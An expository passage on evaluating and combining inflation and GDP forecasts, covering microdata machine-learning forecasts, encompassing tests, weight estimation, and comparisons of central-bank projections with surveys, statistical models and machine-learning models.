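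For each month and each of 11 spending categories, they calculate the share of prices that did not change, and the average and nine deciles of the changes that did occur. Twelve months of these statistics give 1,452 predictors. XGBoost, the boosted-tree method, then forecasts monthly inflation 1 to 24 months ahead, using a rolling window of 120 months. At each forecast origin, they tune it on the latest 48 outcomes known by then.

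They compare this microdata forecast with a univariate model that uses only past inflation and a macro forecast that applies XGBoost to 36 economic and financial series. The table shows mean absolute errors, which give large misses less influence than squared errors do.

| Comparison | 2015–2019 | 2020–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Microdata forecast against univariate model | Worse at all 24 horizons | Better at 23 of 24 horizons, by up to 39% |
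| Combination of all three against univariate model | 1.2% worse on average | Better at all 24 horizons, by 16% on average |
| Combination of all three against combination without microdata | No change on average | Better at 19 of 24 horizons, by 2.9% on average |

Both the microdata forecast and the univariate model missed the rise in inflation in 2021–2022, so none of the gain came from predicting the surge. The microdata forecast then showed a gradual decline, while the univariate model predicted that inflation would stay high. Twelve months ahead, the microdata forecast's advantage after 2020 was only 1.8%.

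Chen and colleagues needed a test for short periods of better performance. In their simulations, a one-sided fluctuation test with windows of 6 to 12 months rejected between 16% and 51% of true null hypotheses at a nominal 5% level. Their alternative, the scan test, has the null hypothesis that the new forecast is no more accurate than the benchmark in any month at any horizon. It considers every interval of 6 to 12 months and every horizon, 34,776 combinations in all. For each combination it adds up the monthly differences in absolute error, D, and calculates

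sum of D / (L^0.4 × Q^0.1)

where L is the length of the interval and Q is the sum of squared deviations of D from its average in the interval. An ordinary t-ratio would rely much more on Q, which is too noisy in such short intervals. The test statistic is the largest of these values. To find its distribution under the null, the bootstrap multiplies the deviations by random numbers centred on zero and recalculates the maximum 4,999 times.

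Against the univariate model, the microdata forecast narrowly passes the scan test at the 5% level (p = 0.041). With an exponent of 0.15 on Q instead of 0.1, the p-value is 0.052. The full-sample test does not reject (p = 0.15). Against the macro forecast, the microdata forecast passes the full-sample test (p = 0.026) but not the scan test (p = 0.26). Chen and colleagues add a forecast to the combination if, for each forecast already in it, at least one of the two tests rejects. This rule admits useless forecasts more than 5% of the time.

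The combination uses the Fixed Share algorithm, which gives all three forecasts a starting weight of one third. When an outcome arrives, the algorithm takes 2% of each forecast's weight and splits the total equally among the three. It then multiplies each weight by exp(−0.5 × absolute error) and rescales the weights to sum to one. If the first absolute errors are 0.2, 0.4 and 1.0 points, the weights become 0.39, 0.35 and 0.26. The outcome of a 12-month-ahead forecast is known only 12 months later, so the algorithm repeats the 2% redistribution for each month of waiting, which brings the weights to 0.38, 0.35 and 0.28. The redistribution also lets a forecast with a bad record regain weight quickly if it starts to do well.

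The average weight on the microdata forecast rose from 0.21 before 2020 to 0.41 afterwards at the six-month horizon, but only from 0.32 to 0.36 at the twelve-month horizon. Adding the microdata forecast to the other two reduced the error by only 2.9%, so most of the combination's 16% gain would have been available without it. The 2.9% reduction was highly significant in a test averaged over all horizons (p = 0.001), but not in the same test for 2015–2019 (p = 0.55).

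The result also depends on splitting the sample at 2020, which the researchers did knowing that inflation had surged. The data cleaning relies slightly on future information too, because it drops some isolated price quotes according to whether the next month has one. The benchmarks are statistical models, whereas a Bank of England forecast contains staff judgement and other data, so the study doesn't show whether microdata would add anything to the Bank's forecast.

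### Why a significant λ may not improve the next forecast

Even if the true λ never changes, the bank has to use an estimate of it. In the running example, a weight w on the new forecast gives a mean squared error of

0.87 + 0.89 × (w − 0.38)²

so the loss depends on how far w is from the best weight. The table compares the best weight with an equal weight and with estimates one standard error off, using the standard errors of 0.16 for independent errors and 0.26 for overlapping year-ahead forecasts.

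| Weight on the new forecast | w | Mean squared error | Improvement on the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best weight | 0.38 | 0.87 | 13% |
| Equal weights | 0.50 | 0.88 | 12% |
| Estimate one standard error off, independent errors | 0.23 or 0.54 | 0.89 | 11% |
| Estimate one standard error off, overlapping errors | 0.12 or 0.64 | 0.93 | 7% |

Equal weights do better here than a typical estimated weight, although 0.5 is not the best weight. With independent errors, the analyst would need about 70 forecasts before the estimated weight beat equal weights on average. With overlapping year-ahead forecasts, the analyst would need about 190 quarters, or nearly 50 years. In roughly one in seven records of overlapping forecasts, the estimate is so far off (below 0 or above 0.76) that the combination is less accurate than the benchmark alone.

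A bank that adopts the new forecast only after a significant test, and then uses the estimated weight, will always give the forecast too much weight. With a standard error of 0.26 and a one-sided critical value of 1.94, λ is significant only if its estimate is above 0.50, but its true value is 0.38.

Simple averages often beat combinations with estimated weights, a finding economists call the forecast combination puzzle. But equal weights are a poor choice if the new forecast is much less accurate than the benchmark. If its root mean squared error were 1.5 instead of 1.1, with the same error correlation of 0.6, equal weights would raise the mean squared error from 1.00 to 1.26. The best weight on the new forecast would be 0.07.

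A compromise is to move the estimated weight halfway towards 0.5. With independent errors, the halfway weight adds 0.009 to mean squared error on average, compared with 0.022 for the estimated weight and 0.012 for equal weights. With overlapping errors, the halfway weight adds 0.018, so equal weights are still better.

### Regularised and corrected combinations

Su, Guo and Zhang (2026), in *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts*, have a more general version of this compromise. Their method penalises weights that differ from a set of prior weights based on past accuracy, and it gives less weight to forecasts far from the consensus. In the simplest version, the weights minimise

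Σ wᵢ² (fᵢ − m)² + κ Σ (wᵢ − sᵢ)²

where m is the centre of the forecasts, sᵢ is the prior weight on forecast i, and κ sets the strength of the penalty. The weights must be non-negative and sum to one. Su and colleagues tested the method on the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, whose members come and go, so that many have short or interrupted records. It was more accurate than methods that use only current forecasts and methods that use only past performance, and did consistently well when the two parts of the formula had similar influence.

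With only a benchmark and a new forecast, both are the same distance D from their average, so neither is closer to the consensus. The weight on the new forecast becomes

w = (0.5 D² + κ s) / (D² + κ)

which is an average of 0.5 and the prior weight s. For forecasts of 2.0% and 2.9%, with s = 0.38 and κ = 0.2, w is 0.44. If the forecasts were three points apart, w would be 0.49. The method therefore moves towards equal weights when the forecasts disagree most.

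Liu and Vasnev (2026), in *Corrected Forecast Combinations*, keep the weights unchanged and add half of the combined forecast's latest error to its next forecast. They apply this to an example from Bates and Granger's 1969 article, monthly forecasts of air passenger miles in 1953. The two original forecasts had mean squared errors of 196 and 188, and their simple average had 150. The errors of the average had a correlation of about 0.54 from one month to the next, and the correction reduced its mean squared error to 103. This was a larger gain than combining the forecasts had given, but it comes from 12 months of data and a correction chosen after seeing the errors.

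Liu and Vasnev provide broader evidence from the Survey of Professional Forecasters. They find that correcting the average forecast by about half the last error often improves it materially, in periods before and after 2000 and around the financial crisis and the pandemic. The correction also makes combinations with estimated weights, which had performed poorly, competitive. The gains largely disappear for forecasts four quarters ahead, or when the forecaster has to use an older error. The method is therefore less useful for year-ahead inflation forecasts, because their latest known error can be badly out of date, as the Bank of England's was in February 2023.

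### A live trial

Chen and colleagues think it unrealistic to expect forecasters to replace an established model with a new, opaque one because of backtests alone. They suggest keeping the old model and giving the new one a weight of zero, or a small one, that changes with its results. A bank can also record a combination for several years without publishing it. The trial needs rules that nobody can adjust once the outcomes arrive:

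1. Fix the weight rule before the first forecast. It can be a constant, such as 0.5, or an algorithm with all its settings written down. Specify the target, the horizon and the data vintage for the outcome at the same time.
2. Log the benchmark, the new forecast and the combination at each origin, with the same data cut-off and before the bank publishes its own forecast. Don't show the new forecast to the staff who make the benchmark. If they move towards it, the gap shrinks, and the record no longer shows what the benchmark would have missed.
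3. Freeze the new model's code, or write down a schedule for refitting it. A redesigned model starts a new record, and the old version can keep running alongside it.
4. Set a review date by the number of outcomes, and don't test for significance every quarter until then. Twelve year-ahead outcomes take about four years to collect.
5. Write down how the review will change the weight.

The review provides only weak evidence. After 12 outcomes, the standard error of λ in the running example is 0.29 with independent errors and 0.47 with overlapping ones. A combination with equal weights has a long-run mean squared error 12% below the benchmark's, but its mean squared error would still be higher than the benchmark's in about a third of 12-quarter trials with independent errors and about a fifth of 40-quarter trials.

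The weight should therefore change slowly. One simple rule treats the starting weight as if it came from 40 earlier quarters and averages it with the trial's own estimate in proportion to the number of quarters. If the bank starts at 0.5 and the 12 outcomes give an estimate of −0.2, the new weight is

(40 × 0.5 + 12 × (−0.2)) / 52 ≈ 0.34

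## Evidence on official forecasts against surveys and models

A new forecast can add more information to a weak benchmark than to a strong one. Official inflation forecasts have been strong benchmarks, though their lead over surveys and simple models has narrowed. Most of the evidence comes from the United States, because the Federal Reserve releases its staff's forecasts after five years and researchers can then compare them with private forecasts from the same month or quarter.

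### The Federal Reserve's lead on inflation

In *Federal Reserve Information and the Behavior of Interest Rates* (2000), Christina and David Romer ran form (b), the regression of the outcome on a constant and both forecasts, with the Fed staff's forecast as f1 and a private forecast as f2. According to Hubert's *Revisiting the Greenbook's Relative Forecasting Performance* (2014), they found a weight near one on the staff's forecast and near zero on the private one for 1969 to 1991. Romer and Romer attributed the staff's advantage to the resources the Fed devotes to forecasting, not to inside knowledge of its future decisions.

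Hubert repeated the regression on later samples, as did D'Agostino and Whelan (2008) in *Federal Reserve Information During the Great Moderation* and Guisinger, McCracken and Owyang (2023) in *Reconsidering the Fed's Inflation Forecasting Advantage*, a St. Louis Fed paper first issued in 2022. The first two studies use the Survey of Professional Forecasters as the private forecast, and the third uses Blue Chip, a monthly survey. All three measure inflation with the GDP deflator, a price index for everything the economy produces.

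The table shows the weights for inflation four quarters ahead, with standard errors in brackets. Guisinger and colleagues publish p-values, so their standard errors are calculated from those.

| Study | Period | Forecasts | Weight on staff forecast, β1 | Weight on private forecast, β2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D'Agostino and Whelan | 1974–1991 | 69 | 1.57 | −0.53 |
| Hubert | 1974–2001 | 109 | 1.22 (0.24) | −0.18 (0.22) |
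| Guisinger and colleagues | 1980–1993 | 109 | 1.18 (0.30) | −0.32 (0.28) |
| Hubert | 1987–2001 | 58 | 0.95 (0.35) | 0.09 (0.43) |
| D'Agostino and Whelan | 1992–2001 | 40 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Hubert | 1992–2001 | 40 | 0.39 (0.48) | 0.05 (0.46) |
| Guisinger and colleagues | 1994–2016 | 182 | 0.10 | −0.19 (0.25) |

D'Agostino and Whelan report only significance levels. Both of their weights for 1974–1991 are significant at the 1% level, and neither weight for 1992–2001 is significant at the 10% level.

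The private forecast never has a clearly positive weight, and in the first row its weight is clearly negative. If the staff forecast 6% and the survey 5%, that regression predicts about 6.6%, so the best combination was further from the survey than the staff's own forecast was. This pattern would arise if the staff had adjusted to news faster than the survey but still not far enough, much as in Fair and Shiller's account of their own negative weight. Strictly speaking, the staff's forecast did not encompass the survey in those years, because an analyst could have used the survey to improve it, though not by averaging the two.

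The small weights in the other rows do not prove that private forecasts were useless, because the estimates are imprecise. In Hubert's longest sample, the 95% interval for the survey's weight runs from about −0.62 to 0.26. For 1992–2001 it runs from −0.84 to 0.95, which includes both zero and nearly full weight.

Timing does not explain the staff's early lead. Hubert paired the survey with the staff's forecast from the previous quarter, which gave the survey an extra quarter of news. With early releases of the outcome, the older staff forecast of inflation four quarters after the survey date still had a weight of 0.92 (standard error 0.24), against 0.18 (0.29) for the survey. One quarter ahead, the weights were 0.72 (0.21) and 0.31 (0.23). With fully revised data, the survey's weight one quarter ahead rose to 0.60 (0.20), so on that measure the extra news was enough to make the survey useful.

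The staff's forecasts of output growth had hardly any advantage in accuracy. Hubert's weights one quarter ahead, for 1981–2001, were 0.53 (0.30) on the staff's forecast and 0.63 (0.37) on the survey, and the mean squared errors were 4.61 and 4.62. In D'Agostino and Whelan's later sample, the staff's growth forecasts four quarters ahead had a mean squared error 29% higher than that of a forecast that repeated the average past growth rate, and the survey's was 6% higher. Anyone proposing a new growth forecast should therefore compare it with that average before comparing it with the official projection.

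### Why the lead shrank

D'Agostino and Whelan found that the staff kept their lead for the current quarter, where the weight on their inflation forecast was 0.71 in 1992–2001 and highly significant. Three and four quarters ahead, the weight was no longer significant. In regressions on rolling ten-year samples, the t-ratio on the staff's forecast of inflation four quarters ahead was significant in almost all windows centred before the early 1990s, then fell steadily while the survey's rose. The standard errors changed little, so the t-ratios moved because the weights did.

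Inflation had also become harder to predict, even though forecast errors were smaller. The coefficient in a regression of quarterly inflation on its previous value fell from 0.84 in the earlier period to 0.32 in the later one. The two forecasts together explained 65% of the variation in inflation four quarters ahead before 1992 and 10% afterwards.

Hubert's results for the same decade are more favourable to the staff. The staff's mean squared error for 1992–2001 was 0.75 four quarters ahead, against 1.30 for the survey, a difference with a p-value of 0.002. The two results are compatible because mean squared error includes any steady bias, which the constant in form (b) removes, and the rest of inflation's movements were mostly unpredictable for both forecasters. A central bank choosing one of the two forecasts would still have picked the staff's, but it was unclear whether that forecast's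 ups and downs contained information.

The result is starker in Guisinger and colleagues' longer sample, which runs to 2016. The regression has a constant of 2.05 and predicts inflation of 1.9% when both forecasts are 2%, and 1.8% when both are 3%. Movements in the forecasts did not help predict inflation a year later, and a constant forecast of about 2% would have done as well. A new forecast evaluated on a calm period like this also needs to beat that constant forecast, subject to the caution about persistent errors that applies to any such benchmark.

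Guisinger and colleagues conclude that the staff's forecasts never encompassed the private ones after 1994. Their test is the strict version, in which the null sets β1 = 1 and β2 = 0 together, and it rejects at every horizon. But the private weight is not significantly different from zero at any horizon up to six quarters. The rejections come mainly from a staff weight far below one, so they show that the staff's forecasts were badly scaled, and not that private forecasters knew more. As further evidence of the staff's decline they cite a 2020 working paper by Lukas Hoesch, Barbara Rossi and Tatevik Sekhposyan, *Has the Information Channel of Monetary Policy Disappeared?*

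### Did the staff know the interest-rate path?

One explanation for the early lead is that the staff based their inflation forecasts on an assumed path of interest rates, and the Fed had a better idea than outsiders of what it would do. From 1994 the Fed announced more about its intentions, which would have reduced that advantage. Guisinger and colleagues tested this explanation in two ways.

Their first method removes from the staff's forecast anything outsiders could not have known. They regress that forecast on Blue Chip's forecasts of inflation, the three-month Treasury bill rate, unemployment and output growth, and use the fitted values in form (b) instead. For the years before 1994, the strict test then rejects at all but two horizons, which they interpret as a sign that the staff's lead came from information that private forecasters lacked. Four quarters ahead, however, the test rejects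 even though the weight on the private forecast is negative (−0.28, with a p-value of 0.41) and the weight on the fitted forecast is 0.99. They acknowledge that the method also can't identify which of the staff's private information mattered, because it removes all of it and not only the policy path.

The second method uses Eurodollar futures, contracts whose prices reflect expected short-term interest rates. Guisinger and colleagues separate periods when the staff had the rate path roughly right and the market did not from periods when both were right or both were wrong. If the staff's lead over private forecasters came from the rate path, the staff's forecasts should encompass private forecasts only in the first group.

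| Inflation four quarters ahead | Forecasts | Weight on staff forecast | Weight on private forecast | p-value of the strict test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff right about rates, market wrong | 42 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Both right or both wrong | 160 | 0.61 | 0.09 | 0.03 |

The test rejects in only one group, as the explanation predicts. But the weights are nearly the same in both groups, and the second has almost four times as many forecasts, so the different results may come from sample size alone.

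The size of the errors provides stronger support. At horizons of two quarters or more, private inflation forecasts were more accurate when the market had predicted the rate path correctly. By their estimate, differences in knowledge of the path account for 20% to 30% of the gap between the staff's and private forecasters' mean squared errors. Most of the gap therefore has other causes, possibly including the large staff that Romer and Romer had in mind.

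### The euro area

Candelon and Roccazzella compared nine forecasts of euro-area inflation at once, using the encompassing test with non-negative weights described earlier. Five came from the staff of the European Central Bank (ECB), the European Commission, the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the ECB's survey of professional forecasters. The other four came from simple statistical models that Candelon and Roccazzella ran on the data available at the time. Each forecast was for average inflation in the current calendar year, and the forecasts cover 2009 to 2022.

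The ECB had the smallest root mean squared error, at 0.50 percentage points, followed by an ARIMA model, which uses only past inflation, at 0.52. The Commission had 0.78, the survey 0.82, the IMF 0.93 and the OECD 0.99. Some of these differences reflect publication dates. The ARIMA forecast includes each month's inflation as soon as it is published, while the IMF and OECD may publish only twice a year, so their latest forecasts can be months old. Candelon and Roccazzella estimated the weights separately for the end of the first, second and third month of each quarter and averaged the results. This evens out differences in release month, such as between a May release by the Commission and a June release by the ECB, but it doesn't correct for the age of an old IMF forecast.

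For 2009–2021, the ECB's forecast had the largest weight on average, but no forecast encompassed all the others, so the others could still add information. When 2022 was included, the ECB's weight was no longer significant at the 5% level under any of several ways of combining the forecasts. Its weight also fell substantially over time in rolling-window estimates, a decline the study associates with uncertainty, monetary policy and financial conditions.

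The 56 quarters contain only 14 annual outcomes, because four quarterly forecasts share each one, and the ECB loses its lead only when one of those outcomes is added. The ECB's median error was 0.01 points and its largest was 2.92. A single extreme episode can determine the weights, as in the invented record with a four-quarter surge. With so few outcomes, it is also easy to find economic conditions that happened to move with them. The study is stronger evidence that the ECB's forecast left something out than that its information has permanently deteriorated.

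Survey forecasts can be as hard for statistical models to beat as central bank forecasts. Candelon and Roccazzella cite a 2007 study by Ang, Bekaert and Wei, in which the US Survey of Professional Forecasters consistently had the largest weight when combined with time-series forecasts of inflation.

### The Bank of England against its own models

In January 2026 Abiry and colleagues compared the Bank of England's forecasts from 2015 to 2025 with those of four models. The two simplest are a random walk, which repeats the last known value, and an autoregression, which uses up to two past values. The third is the Bank's 20-variable Bayesian vector autoregression (BVAR), a statistical model estimated with a method that pulls its many coefficients towards simple values. The fourth is COMPASS, the Bank's structural model, which is based on a theory of how households and firms behave. Staff ran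 the BVAR and COMPASS both with the models' own paths for interest rates, energy and other assumptions and with the Bank's.

The table shows each model's root mean squared error for inflation divided by the Bank's. A number above 1 means the Bank was more accurate.

| Model | h = 0 | h = 1 | h = 2 | h = 4 | h = 8 | h = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 3.22 | 1.66 | 1.61 | 1.37 | 1.53 | 1.41 |
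| Autoregression | 3.21 | 1.78 | 1.62 | 1.22 | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| BVAR, own paths | 5.61 | 3.49 | 2.75 | 1.73 | 1.09 | 1.04 |
| BVAR, Bank's paths | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.13 | 1.03 | 1.00 |
| COMPASS, own paths | 3.13 | 1.78 | 1.59 | 1.20 | 1.02 | 1.05 |
| COMPASS, Bank's paths | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Number of outcomes | 43 | 42 | 41 | 39 | 35 | 31 |

The Bank's accuracy advantage is large for the current quarter, when its staff can use detailed monthly price data. It almost disappears at two years ahead, where a model that uses only past inflation has errors just 2% larger.

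COMPASS with the Bank's paths does 8% or 9% better than the published forecast two and three years ahead, which raises the question of what judgement adds at those horizons. But this lead is small, and it comes from 31 to 35 overlapping outcomes. The comparison also uses a 2025 version of COMPASS, whose developers had improved its treatment of energy to capture recent inflation better. Although the backtest uses only the data available at each date, the model's design benefits from hindsight about the energy shock of 2022.

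The entries of exactly 1.00 show that, for the current quarter, the two models that use the Bank's paths are as accurate as the Bank for inflation. Their average error for GDP growth is also the same as the Bank's, at 0.31 points. This suggests that the models start from the Bank's own estimate of the current quarter. If so, λ is undefined for that quarter, and at longer horizons it should be interpreted as cautiously as for any model that takes the benchmark as an input.

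The Bank of England concluded from results for inflation, growth, wages and unemployment that no alternative, including its survey of external forecasters, would have outperformed its forecasts over the past decade. Laura Coroneo's 2025 study is less favourable on the comparison with external forecasters. Abiry and colleagues summarise it as finding that the Bank consistently beat statistical models on inflation but did not systematically beat external forecasters, except one year ahead, where those forecasters had tended to predict too much inflation.

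That exception is weak evidence about how informative the forecasts are, because a forecast with a steady bias can still be informative, as in comparison B of the invented dataset. External forecasts one year ahead therefore remain a good candidate for an encompassing test.

Other central banks have published similar comparisons since the pandemic. Abiry and colleagues describe a 2022 evaluation in which New Zealand's central bank was about as accurate as large private institutions, and a 2023 one in which Sweden's was as accurate or better. Like the Bank's own report, these studies show that official forecasts compared well with the alternatives, but not whether combining the two would have improved accuracy.

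### What an encompassing test would add

Abiry and colleagues test accuracy, bias and efficiency, and repeat some of the tests in rolling windows. None of these tests estimates how much weight a model should get alongside the Bank's forecast. The Bank's published code has the same gap, since neither the function list in the Bank of England's *Tests* nor the feature list in its *A package for Forecast Evaluation* includes an encompassing test. The Bank's *Forecast Evaluation Methodology* recommends benchmark comparisons whenever the question is how much value a forecast adds, but the ratio of the forecast's errors to the benchmark's can't answer that question by itself.

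The next table shows why. It gives λ, the best weight on each model, calculated from the ratios for inflation four quarters ahead, for two possible correlations between the model's errors and the Bank's. The calculation ignores bias.

| Model | Error ratio, h = 4 | λ if the correlation is 0.6 | λ if the correlation is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 1.37 | 0.14 | −0.57 |
| Autoregression | 1.22 | 0.26 | −0.34 |
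| BVAR, own paths | 1.73 | −0.02 | −0.63 |
| BVAR, Bank's paths | 1.13 | 0.35 | −0.07 |
| COMPASS, own paths | 1.20 | 0.28 | −0.29 |
| COMPASS, Bank's paths | 1.01 | 0.49 | 0.45 |

If the models' errors had a correlation of 0.6 with the Bank's, most of the models would get a useful weight alongside the Bank's forecast despite being less accurate. At 0.9, only COMPASS with the Bank's paths would. Abiry and colleagues do not report the correlations, but the higher figure may be closer to the truth because the energy shock of 2022 surprised every forecaster. Two and three years ahead, COMPASS with the Bank's paths has smaller errors than the Bank, so its estimated weight must be above one half whatever the correlation.

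Anyone can fill the gap with the package, which includes the forecasts and outcomes from the Bank's report. Its Diebold–Mariano function takes a horizon and one column of numbers, which need not be differences in squared errors, so an analyst can enter the products d, corrected for bias, and get the encompassing statistic S with the small-sample correction. The function reports a two-sided p-value, and the one-sided p-value is half of it when S is positive. Fixed-smoothing critical values would be safer beyond the shortest horizon.

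Excluding the pandemic quarters, Abiry and colleagues reject at most horizons the hypothesis that the Bank's GDP growth forecasts are unbiased and correctly scaled, so form (b) is the better choice. They also find that, at horizons of up to nine quarters, inflation tended to exceed the Bank's forecast when the Bank was predicting stronger GDP growth. A new inflation forecast could get weight in the regression just by exploiting that pattern. Adding the Bank's growth forecast to the regression would show whether it had done so, much as the lagged-error check does for past mistakes. If so, the remedy would be to recalibrate the Bank's models.

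The test would have little power at the longest horizon, where the 31 outcomes contain only two full non-overlapping stretches. At four quarters ahead there are 39 outcomes, so the test would have about as much power as in the running example with overlapping errors.

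## Evidence on machine-learning forecasts against official ones

Several central banks now run machine-learning models alongside their official forecasts, but most published studies compare only accuracy. An accuracy comparison does not determine λ, the best weight on the new forecast when it is combined with the benchmark, and few researchers run the encompassing regression that would estimate it. Many studies also use a simple statistical model as the benchmark instead of the bank's own projection.

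### Gains over simple models

*AI-based forecasting in Sweden* (den Reijer, Stockhammar and colleagues, 2025), a study from Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, uses a random forest and a neural network with 120 Swedish and foreign series to forecast monthly changes in consumer prices and in an early indicator of GDP. It tests the forecasts on January 2017 to February 2024. The table shows each model's root mean squared error for inflation divided by that of a random walk, which predicts that the latest monthly change will repeat. The factor model is a linear regression on a few common movements in all the series.

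| Model | 1 month ahead | 2 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregression | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| Factor model | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 1.12 |
| Random forest | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| Neural network | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 1.06 |

The random forest has the smallest errors at every horizon, but the autoregression achieves most of the same gain up to six months ahead. The forest's errors are 5% to 10% smaller than the autoregression's. A Diebold–Mariano test of that difference gives p-values of about 0.10 at horizons of one and two months. For the GDP indicator, the differences between models are not significant.

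den Reijer and colleagues conclude that nonlinearity matters more for accuracy than the amount of data. Their evidence is that the linear factor model, which uses all the series, did no better overall than the autoregression, while the forest did better even with a reduced set of inputs. That conclusion relies on a narrow lead over the autoregression. They also tuned the models once, on the whole dataset, so outcomes from the test period helped to choose the forecasts. They report that this did not significantly change the results.

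The Bank of England's record gives a rough idea of whether a model that beats an autoregression would also beat an official forecast. One year ahead, an autoregression's inflation errors were 1.22 times the Bank's, so a model 7% more accurate than the autoregression would still have been about 14% less accurate than the Bank. Two years ahead, the autoregression's errors were only 2% larger than the Bank's, so a model with the same 7% advantage would have been more accurate than the Bank.

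Blaha (2026), a Czech National Bank study, forecasts Czech inflation with a quantile regression forest, which predicts a whole distribution of outcomes. The method turns that distribution into a single forecast using weights that change over time, and it is more accurate than conventional linear models. Like the UK microdata study, this one shows that a method works against statistical benchmarks, but not what it would add to an official projection.

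### Dutch inflation and the official forecast

*Forecasting Dutch inflation using machine learning methods* (Berben, Rasiawan and de Winter, 2025, forthcoming in the *International Journal of Central Banking*) uses a harder benchmark, the official inflation forecasts of the Dutch central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank. The study drew on 129 monthly series, which grew to 532 possible predictors with lags and a few summary factors. Each model learned from the latest 18 years of data and forecast headline inflation and three of its components up to 12 months ahead, from 2010 to 2023. The official forecasts go only ten months ahead, so the comparison stops there.

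The machine-learning models beat a random walk, especially for services inflation and core inflation (which excludes energy and food). They did not consistently beat the bank's forecasts. The exception was inflation in non-energy industrial goods, where some models were more accurate than the bank at some horizons.

Ridge regression, a linear method that shrinks all its coefficients towards zero, performed best overall, and random forests did not consistently beat linear models. The Riksbank reached nearly the opposite conclusion about nonlinearity.

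The other result is that models often did better when they forecast each monthly price change separately and then added the changes up. When the forecast horizon is under a year, some of the months in the 12-month inflation rate have already passed. Three months ahead, nine of the 12 monthly changes are already in the data, and ten months ahead, two are. Adding up monthly forecasts uses these known changes exactly, while a model that forecasts the 12-month rate directly has to estimate their effect. Official forecasters know these changes too, so a direct model could get a low λ because of how it handles them, even if its predictors are informative.

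The bank's forecasters were also at a disadvantage because the models used revised versions of series such as industrial production. Berben and colleagues allowed for publication delays, but no large dataset of past vintages exists for the Netherlands. Consumer prices are not revised, which limits the problem. Any bias from the revised data probably favoured the models, which makes their failure to beat the bank consistently more convincing.

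Berben and colleagues ask whether adding machine-learning models to a bank's existing toolkit brings tangible benefits, but their error ratios and Diebold–Mariano tests provide only a partial answer. Ignoring bias, where a model was more accurate than the bank over the period studied, the best combination of the two forecasts put more than half the weight on the model. The best weight on a less accurate model may still have been large.

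The lead in industrial goods also needs confirmation on new data. The study tries many models, and each has 40 chances to beat the bank (four inflation measures at ten horizons). The roughly 160 monthly forecasts made ten months ahead cover only about 16 non-overlapping periods, one of which contains the surge that took headline inflation to 17.1% in September 2022.

### Czech GDP: a model almost as accurate as economists

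Machine-learning models have come closer to matching the accuracy of official forecasters on GDP. Berben and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Yoon in which boosted trees and random forests forecast Japanese growth more accurately than the International Monetary Fund and the Bank of Japan.

Since 2023, the Czech National Bank has compared a random forest's forecasts of quarterly GDP with those of its economists in real time. According to EconoTimes' *Czech central bank AI matches economists in GDP forecasts* (2026), the bank's governor reported an average error of 0.22 percentage points for the forest and 0.21 for the economists, in a speech published by the Bank for International Settlements on 19 November 2026. The forest averages 1,000 simple models, each using a random part of the data, and runs without human intervention, while the economists combine all the bank's models with their own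 judgement. Both forecasts are made on the same day from the same data, so later data cannot explain the forest's performance.

The governor predicted that the machine would soon be better than the economists. For a bank that can use both, it is more useful to know how much combining them would improve accuracy. The table treats the two averages as root mean squared errors. If they are mean absolute errors, the percentages are the same as long as the two sets of errors have distributions of the same shape. The last column assumes 15 independent outcomes, the most that quarterly data could have provided between the start of 2023 and November 2026.

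| Correlation of the errors | Best weight λ on the random forest | Combined error | Improvement on the economists | Standard error of λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.44 | 0.192 | 9% | 0.26 |
| 0.8 | 0.38 | 0.203 | 3% | 0.39 |
| 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.208 | 1% | 0.56 |
| 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.210 | 0.01% | 0.79 |

If the errors of the machine-learning and economists' forecasts have a correlation of 0.8, combining the two would be about 3% more accurate than using the economists' forecasts alone. At a correlation of 0.95, there would be almost no gain. Such high correlations are plausible because both sets of forecasts use the same data and miss the same surprises.

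Fifteen outcomes are far too few to estimate the weight λ. With a correlation of 0.8, a one-sided test would need about 93 quarters, or 23 years, to have an 80% chance of detecting a weight of 0.38. Estimating the weight from 15 outcomes would also lose about as much accuracy as combining the forecasts gains. A simple average of the two forecasts avoids that loss and would still be 2.9% more accurate than the economists' forecasts.

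The economists may also be using the forest already, since they combine all the bank's models. If they used it perfectly, their forecast would encompass it and λ would be zero. With these two error sizes, λ is zero when the correlation between the errors is 0.21/0.22, or about 0.955. If the economists do use the forest, a λ near zero would be a reason to keep it running, because their accuracy would partly depend on it. To test whether it does, the bank would have to record what the economists would forecast without seeing the forest's result.

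Rusnák (2013), in *Nowcasting Czech GDP in Real Time*, had already found that a linear factor model was about as accurate as the Czech National Bank's judgemental estimates of current-quarter GDP from 2005 to 2012. The test used the data vintages and publication delays of the time.

### A forecast that tracks the staff's

Equally accurate forecasts can have very different values of λ and very different gains from combining. In a 2023 European Central Bank working paper, Lenza, Moutachaker and Paredes forecast euro-area inflation with a quantile regression forest. Berben and colleagues report that its forecasts were about as accurate as the published projections of the Eurosystem (the ECB and the euro area's national central banks). The forest's forecasts also tracked those projections closely.

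When two forecasts are equally accurate, λ is one half however similar they are, but combining them reduces the mean squared error by λ² × var(e1 − e2), which shrinks as the forecasts become more alike. If the official projection has a root mean squared error of 1.0 and the random forest's forecast typically differs from it by 0.2 points, the combination would reduce the root mean squared error only to 0.98, even with λ = 1.

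A small gap between the two forecasts also makes λ hard to estimate. With 40 independent observations and equally accurate forecasts, the standard error of λ is 0.16 if the forecast errors have a correlation of 0.6, but 0.49 if the correlation is 0.95. At the higher correlation, an encompassing test would usually fail to reject even though the true weight is one half. Combining the forecasts would lower the root mean squared error by only 1.3%, so the bank would lose little by ignoring the new one.

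### Language models and memory

André, Bessec and Goulby (2025), in *LLMs vs. econometric models for nowcasting GDP growth*, asked large language models to forecast French GDP growth without giving them any data, and compared the answers with forecasts from the Banque de France's models. The bank's models did better than the language models in stable periods but worse in exceptional episodes such as the Covid-19 pandemic.

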